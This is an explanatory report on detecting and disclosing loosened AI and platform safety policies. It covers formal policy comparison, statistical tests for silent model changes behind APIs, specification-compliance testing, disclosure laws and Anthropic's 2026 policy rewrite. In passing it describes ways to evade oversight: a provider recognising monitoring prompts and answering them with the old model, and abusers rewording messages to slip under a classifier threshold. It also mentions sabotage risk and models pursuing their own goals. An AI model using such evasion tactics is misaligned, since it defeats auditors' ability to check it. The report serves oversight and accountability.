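Comparing one document at a time isn't enough if several documents decide the outcome together. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a photo store whose policy grants access to another organisation's account without naming any of its users. A user called Ace in that account also has a policy that allows access to the photos, and needs both policies to open them. Checked on its own, the store's policy doesn't appear to let Ace in, so combining separate Zelkova results gives the wrong answer. Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled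 how the policies work together. Similarly, an auditor of an AI system has to compare the complete set of rules, exemptions and routes.

### Why rules in ordinary language are different

A permission rule refers to things that a computer can check exactly, such as a user's name or a file's location. But two careful readers can disagree about what counts as practical help in a rule such as "don't give practical help with a biological weapon", so there is no agreed formula to give the solver. Someone could write one, but the proof would then apply only to that person's interpretation of the rule.

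Barnett and colleagues judged Amazon's written explanation of its authorisation system too high-level to translate directly into a useful logical model, so they based theirs on the structure of the code. They ran about 1,500 test cases through the model, the live system's code and a program they had written by hand from the documentation. The model and the code agreed every time, but the tests revealed two cases that the documentation did not capture, and Amazon revised it. A public summary of a content policy can probably be wrong in the same way, since even documentation for exact rules can be.

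Formal comparison can still cover the settings around a classifier. Suppose a system blocks a request if its score exceeds the threshold and the account has no exemption. A solver could prove that raising the threshold from 50 to 55 newly allows only requests from non-exempt accounts that score above 50 and up to 55. The proof wouldn't show what those requests are about. If the company also retrained the classifier, the same request might get a different score, and the proof would no longer describe what the system lets through.

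The method also suits limits on what an AI agent may do. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a customer-service assistant that may draft an explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund without a separate check. A company can write the permission to issue refunds as an exact rule and formally compare versions of that rule. It still needs a grader to judge whether the drafted explanation misleads the customer.

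### Detecting a changed model from outside

Outsiders without access can archive the public policy pages, as Open Terms Archive does for platforms. An archive reveals wording changes, even unannounced ones, but not changes to settings. Outsiders need a statistical test to find out whether the model behind a service has changed.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a test of whether two samples of answers could have come from the same model. The method needs only the text of the answers, but regularly collecting enough of them is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made the test much cheaper by using log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Some services return these alongside the text.

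They send the single letter "x" repeatedly, ask for one token in reply, and average each token's log probability. The test statistic is

*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *m* is the number of different tokens returned, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s average log probabilities in the earlier and later samples. The researchers then shuffle the samples between the two groups many times. If shuffling rarely produces an *S* as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

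Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for log probabilities. They look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, the reply to such a prompt switches between the two because of rounding and other small variations in the computation. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one token appears.

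They monitor five of these prompts and sample each three times. If a prompt is still tied, its three samples will all match by chance about a quarter of the time. The probability that this happens on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

Both teams measured detection power on open models they had deliberately altered, for example by further training or by deleting some of their weights. The scores below are AUCs, which give the probability that a test ranks a changed model above an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs cover a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

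| Method | What it needs | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Results from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues* | | | |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | Answers only | 0.878 | $332 |
| *Model Equality Testing* | Answers only | 0.670 | $146 |
| *Results from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues* | | | |
| Tied prompts | Answers only | 0.90 | $2.20 |
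| *Model Equality Testing* at temperature 0 | Answers only | 0.88 | $67 |

The two sets of results come from different models and alterations, so small differences between them mean little. The tied-prompt method still scored 0.87 when the only alteration was one step of further training, a far smaller change than most updates a company would make.

Both teams also monitored commercial services. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (models as served by particular providers) hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

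Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used tied prompts and found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. For one of these changes, Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

These tests detect that something changed, but not what. New hardware or a weaker safety policy can trigger them, and they don't distinguish a loosening from a tightening. They would also miss a classifier threshold rising from 50 to 55, because a harmless prompt such as "x" would presumably pass at either setting. They are most useful as an inexpensive alarm that prompts a tester to send a fixed set of borderline requests. The tester should send that set regularly even when the tests detect no change.

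A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep answering them with the old model. Prompts that look like ordinary traffic make this harder, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a test that uses them. According to *DiFR*, for each prompt the auditor compares one answer from the service with about 100 from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor has to run that copy locally, so outsiders can't use the test on a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6.

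### Checking a model against its published specification

An outsider can also test whether a model follows its developer's published rules. Ahmed and colleagues split published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements, such as "be rationally optimistic", and had a language model write test prompts. They kept 20 prompts for each statement, or 2,360 in total, and collected answers from 16 models. Other language models then judged whether each answer complied with the statement.

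Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's document in 84% of cases, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's in 74% (the paper's introduction gives 79%), and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's in 64%. These models are several generations old. The percentages aren't a safety ranking, because each company wrote different rules.

A model can get a low compliance score because a rule is badly worded. A statement in OpenAI's specification told models to prevent imminent harm but to offer only generic advice and disclaim expertise. In one test, the judges marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the statement's narrow wording and missed its intent.

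Rewording a statement in the specification can change a model's score, so a tester checking for a loosened policy needs to score every new model against the same dated specification, with the same prompts and the same judge. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its specification, which makes this easier. The score still wouldn't cover classifier thresholds or customers' exemptions.

The choice of prompts can distort comparisons between models. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's specification less closely than the older GPT-4o. But they had used GPT-4.1 to develop the prompts and selected a mix that included some it handled badly, so the test may have been harder on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o.

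### The case for keeping thresholds secret

Companies can reasonably object to publishing all these settings. If spammers can estimate how a classifier will score a message and know that it blocks scores above 55, they can reword the message until it scores 54. Criminals could use a list of exempt accounts to choose which ones to steal. Persistent abusers can learn some of this by trial and error, but publication would save them the effort and the risk of being caught.

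This is a good argument against publishing the exact values, but not against keeping records or showing them to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could report that the threshold rose on a certain date and that replay released 1,954 requests, 300 of which broke the rules. Abusers would learn that the system had become more lenient, which is of some use to them, but they would not learn where the new boundary lies.

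Hashes also let a company commit to a setting without revealing it. The company would have to add a long random string to the threshold before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash every number from 0 to 100 and look for a match. It would also have to give that string to the auditor.

Amazon's authorisation code is a partial precedent. It is closed-source, and Barnett and colleagues could not describe its internals in detail, but they published their test results and the documentation errors they found. They all worked for Amazon, though, so readers have to trust the company's account of itself. An outside auditor would be more convincing, provided the company can't choose which files the auditor sees.

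Secrecy can also protect a company from its critics and from the courts. Ahmed and colleagues note that developers may conceal their specifications partly because mandatory specifications could make it easier to hold developers liable. A confidential audit doesn't remove that incentive, because an auditor who finds an unexplained loosening of the policy creates a record of it.

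## What companies must disclose when they change the rules

A company that doesn't want a record of loosening its safety policy will probably keep one only if required to. Two laws and two voluntary schemes are relevant, but none of them makes a company publish refusal figures under both the old rule and the new one.

| Regime | Must the company disclose a rule change? | How soon? | With a reason? | With comparable figures? |
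|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, to users, if it significantly changes its terms | No fixed deadline | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it materially modifies its framework for catastrophic risk | Within 30 days | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, to the EU's AI Office; the public may get only a summary | Within five business days | Yes | No |
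| White House accord | Not among the published deadlines | – | – | – |

### Platforms in the European Union

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has applied in full since February 2024. Article 14 requires platforms to describe in their terms and conditions how they restrict what users post, including their moderation policies, procedures and tools. Platforms must also inform users of "any significant change to the terms and conditions", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The Act's preamble gives new rules about permitted content as an example of such a change, so Meta's rewrite of its hate-speech section is the kind of change that should qualify.

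It is much less clear that Article 14 requires notice of a threshold change. Terms of service typically mention automated detection but not the score at which the detector acts, so a platform can raise its threshold from 50 to 55 without editing them. A lawyer could argue that Article 14 covers "procedures", and that a big enough change in how a detector works therefore belongs in the terms. This argument is stronger for YouTube's exemption, because a limit on how much of a video may break the rules is close to a rule about what content is permitted. For thresholds, the more natural reading is that Article 14 requires no notice.

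The transparency reports don't fill this gap. Article 15 requires most platforms to report at least once a year on their removals and complaints, and to give indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Article 24 adds account suspensions and disputes sent to out-of-court settlement bodies. Article 42 makes platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months and break the accuracy indicators down by language. Davy calls the accuracy indicators published so far essentially meaningless. A higher threshold could alter many of the reported numbers, but none of the three articles requires a platform to disclose that it raised a threshold.

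Platforms have had to collect their data for a common reporting template since July 2025. The template standardises the format but, as Davy points out, not the definitions of the metrics. A platform can therefore fill in a cell under one version of its rule in one report and under a different version in the next. The legislators also wrote the list of metrics into the Act and, for Articles 15 and 24, gave the Commission no power to revise the substance of that list. Davy found that the list closely resembles one in a 2020 consultation questionnaire, which had asked companies what they already published voluntarily.

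Each time a platform restricts a post, it must also send a statement of reasons to a public database. Posts that stay up need no statement, so loosening a rule would only reduce the number of entries.

The yearly independent audits come closest to covering thresholds. Under Article 37, the largest platforms must pay an outside auditor to check their compliance with the Act and later publish the report. These platforms must also assess systemic risks every year, taking into account their moderation systems and how they enforce their terms. An auditor who considered a threshold change relevant to those risks could ask for the details. Regulators can order a large platform to explain how its algorithms work, and approved researchers can request data. But Davy found that the first audit reports hardly address how to measure whether moderation is effective. Someone with legal powers could therefore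 find out about a threshold change by asking the right question, but the Act doesn't expressly require a platform to announce it.

### AI developers

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it and review it at least once a year (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). If a developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Large frontier developers are those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Mayer Brown, 2025).

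DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification". The "thresholds" that the framework has to describe are levels of capability at which a model could become catastrophically dangerous. The score at which a classifier blocks a request would instead fall under the measures that the developer applies to reduce the risk. If the developer writes only that classifiers screen requests about biological weapons, it can raise that score without making the framework inaccurate, and it could reasonably conclude that it has modified nothing.

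SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report, including any general restrictions on use, when they release a new or substantially modified model. A company that changes only the classifier in front of a model could reasonably argue that it hasn't modified the model. The framework concerns only catastrophic risk, so a company could relax its rules on harassment or election material without triggering the 30-day disclosure duty.

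The law requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe and justify the redaction and to keep the unredacted version for five years, which helps anyone who investigates later. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A California State Assembly analysis lists independent audits, which would have started in 2030, among the provisions that legislators removed to address opposition.

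The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the code's safety and security chapter fills in the Act's requirements for frontier models. Companies that sign this chapter agree to keep a safety framework and to record in a changelog how and why they updated it, with a version number and date. They give each update to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, within five business days. They publish a summary only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. This procedure is faster than California's, but outsiders may learn less from it. As under SB 53, a framework can describe a classifier without stating its threshold.

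In the United States there is also a federal scheme. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement from September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord originally had no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the White House announced in December:

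| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

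Stan adds that the auditors have no set deadline. The value of their work will depend largely on what they compare the company with. If an auditor checks only whether a company meets its own internal standards, the company can pass by lowering them.

### True statements of compliance

Like a refusal count, a statement that a company followed its policy can stay true while the policy changes. Suppose a policy requires a classifier to stop 99% of test attacks, and the classifier stops 99.2% in the first quarter and 97% in the second. If the company lowers the requirement to 95% between the quarters, it can truthfully report full compliance in both.

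SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework. The second report isn't false, although a prosecutor might call it misleading if the company hid the change. The 30-day rule is more useful because a reader who knows that the requirement fell to 95% can interpret the report correctly.

A small real example comes from 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic had finished the latest ones three days late. It disclosed the delay, said the extra time had allowed better testing, and extended the interval to six months. Under the new rule, the same evaluations would have been almost three months early. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rushed test can underestimate a model's abilities. But someone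 who read only the compliance results would see a breach in one period and none in the next, and might conclude that Anthropic had sped up.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic made a far bigger change on February 24, 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 of the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had presented the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped this commitment and changed several others:

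| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short | Don't train or deploy the model | Publish the risk and the reasons for going ahead; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Capability threshold for automated AI research | The model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher | The model could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for future models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
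| Overall risk assessment | No regular public report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Before the change, a statement that Anthropic had complied with its policy implied that it hadn't deployed a model whose risks it considered unacceptable. Afterwards, the same statement could be true even if Anthropic had deployed such a model. There is no sign that this has happened, and Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. The change weakened its promises about future models.

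On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, but said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out a crossing with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold. Anthropic had published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6 anyway, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work. But version 3.0 doesn't commit it to keep reporting whether its models cross the old threshold.

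Anthropic's main reason was that a single company can't control the total risk. If it paused while less careful competitors continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

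thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered safety commitments from AI companies worthless. In a follow-up post, thezvi wrote that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. They still worried that other companies would use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments, and that Anthropic would largely be evaluating itself. On balance, they preferred an honest change to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

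Anthropic published the new text on the day it took effect and explained the change at length, so this was not a silent loosening. Its documentation was weaker. Its list of versions offers a redline, a copy with the edits marked, for several minor updates but not for version 3.0. In the changelog, Anthropic just describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. A redline of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, but Anthropic could easily have produced a table comparing the main commitments.

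SB 53's 30-day rule probably didn't apply to the rewrite, because Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A developer can therefore have two safety policies, and the duty to justify changes may cover only the one written for the regulator.

Later updates have better records. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4 by July, and its changelog gives a reason for most of that version's changes. The previous version required Anthropic to give a completely unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 loosened this to at least 200 employees, and Anthropic cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. The new version also tightened the policy by requiring Anthropic to disclose redactions in the public version of the report. The statement "we shared the report as our policy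 requires" would conceal both changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of former safety goals, with the dates when the company set and retired them.

Under Version 3.0, each Risk Report must cover "noteworthy cases" in which Anthropic's safeguards have changed since the last report, and the implications for risk. This comes closer to requiring notice of a changed classifier threshold than anything in SB 53 or the Digital Services Act, although Anthropic decides which cases are noteworthy.

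Outside review can catch a misapplied rule. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It could reach this view because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and other unpublished data. By contrast, the policy's annual compliance review covers procedure, not "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could approve a correctly adopted change without asking whether it increased the risk.

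### Voluntary standards for platforms

The Santa Clara Principles, which civil-society groups and academics drew up in 2018 and revised in 2021, call for more disclosure than the Digital Services Act in some respects. They call on platforms to publish the number of removals and appeals under each rule, the main criteria their automated systems use, and how accurate those systems are, including changes over time. A platform that followed the principles closely would have difficulty hiding a much weaker detector. But the principles don't call for platforms to grade the same content under both the old and new versions of a rule when it changes.

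In April 2025, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing January's new rules hastily and outside its regular procedure, without publishing any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. It recommended that Meta identify the harms the changes might cause, report its progress to the Board every six months, and publish its findings. This would add evidence about consequences, which a changelog lacks. However, Meta must follow the Board's decisions only on individual posts and can decline its policy recommendations.

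### A specimen change notice

A short notice next to the statistic would cover most of what these regimes leave out. Here is one from an invented AI company that publishes its refusals every quarter:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statistic affected | Refused requests about pesticides |
| Old rule | Refuse all questions about how poisonous pesticides are to people |
| New rule | Answer them unless the conversation suggests an intention to harm someone |
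| Thresholds, exemptions and graders | No change |
| Announced | September 17, 2026 |
| In force | October 1, 2026 |
| Reason | Most of the refused questions came from farmers and worried parents |
| Check on newly answered requests | Reviewers read 600 at random; in 9, the user appeared to intend harm |

The notice then gives the number of refusals for each quarter under each rule:

| Requests received in | Refusals under the old rule | Refusals under the new rule |
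|---|---|---|
| July–September | **60,000** | 42,000 |
| October–December | 75,000 | **45,000** |

The figures in bold count refusals the company actually made, and the other two come from running the same requests through the other version of the system. Without the notice, readers would see refusals fall by 25%, from 60,000 to 45,000. If the old rule had applied in both quarters, refusals would have risen by 25%, and if the new rule had, by 7%. In the second quarter, the system answered 30,000 requests that it would previously have refused. A sample of 600 of these contained nine harmful cases, which suggests about 450 among the 30,000, with a plausible range of roughly 200 to 850. Readers can then decide whether the benefit of answering the other requests, roughly 29,550, justifies the harmful ones.

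The company has to keep the old version running for another quarter to produce the 75,000 figure. The figure is still approximate, since the new rule may itself have attracted requests. If the company had raised a threshold instead, the notice could leave out the exact value.

The company also needs a fixed test for when to issue a notice, because "material" and "significant" leave it too much discretion. It could commit to issuing one whenever a change allows more than 1% of the requests that the system previously refused, or any request in the most dangerous categories. It should measure the change against the system described in the last notice, not against last week's version. Otherwise it could avoid a notice by raising a threshold from 50 to 55 in five one-point steps. In the earlier classifier example, each step would let through only 50 to 70 more violations, but together they would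 let through 300.
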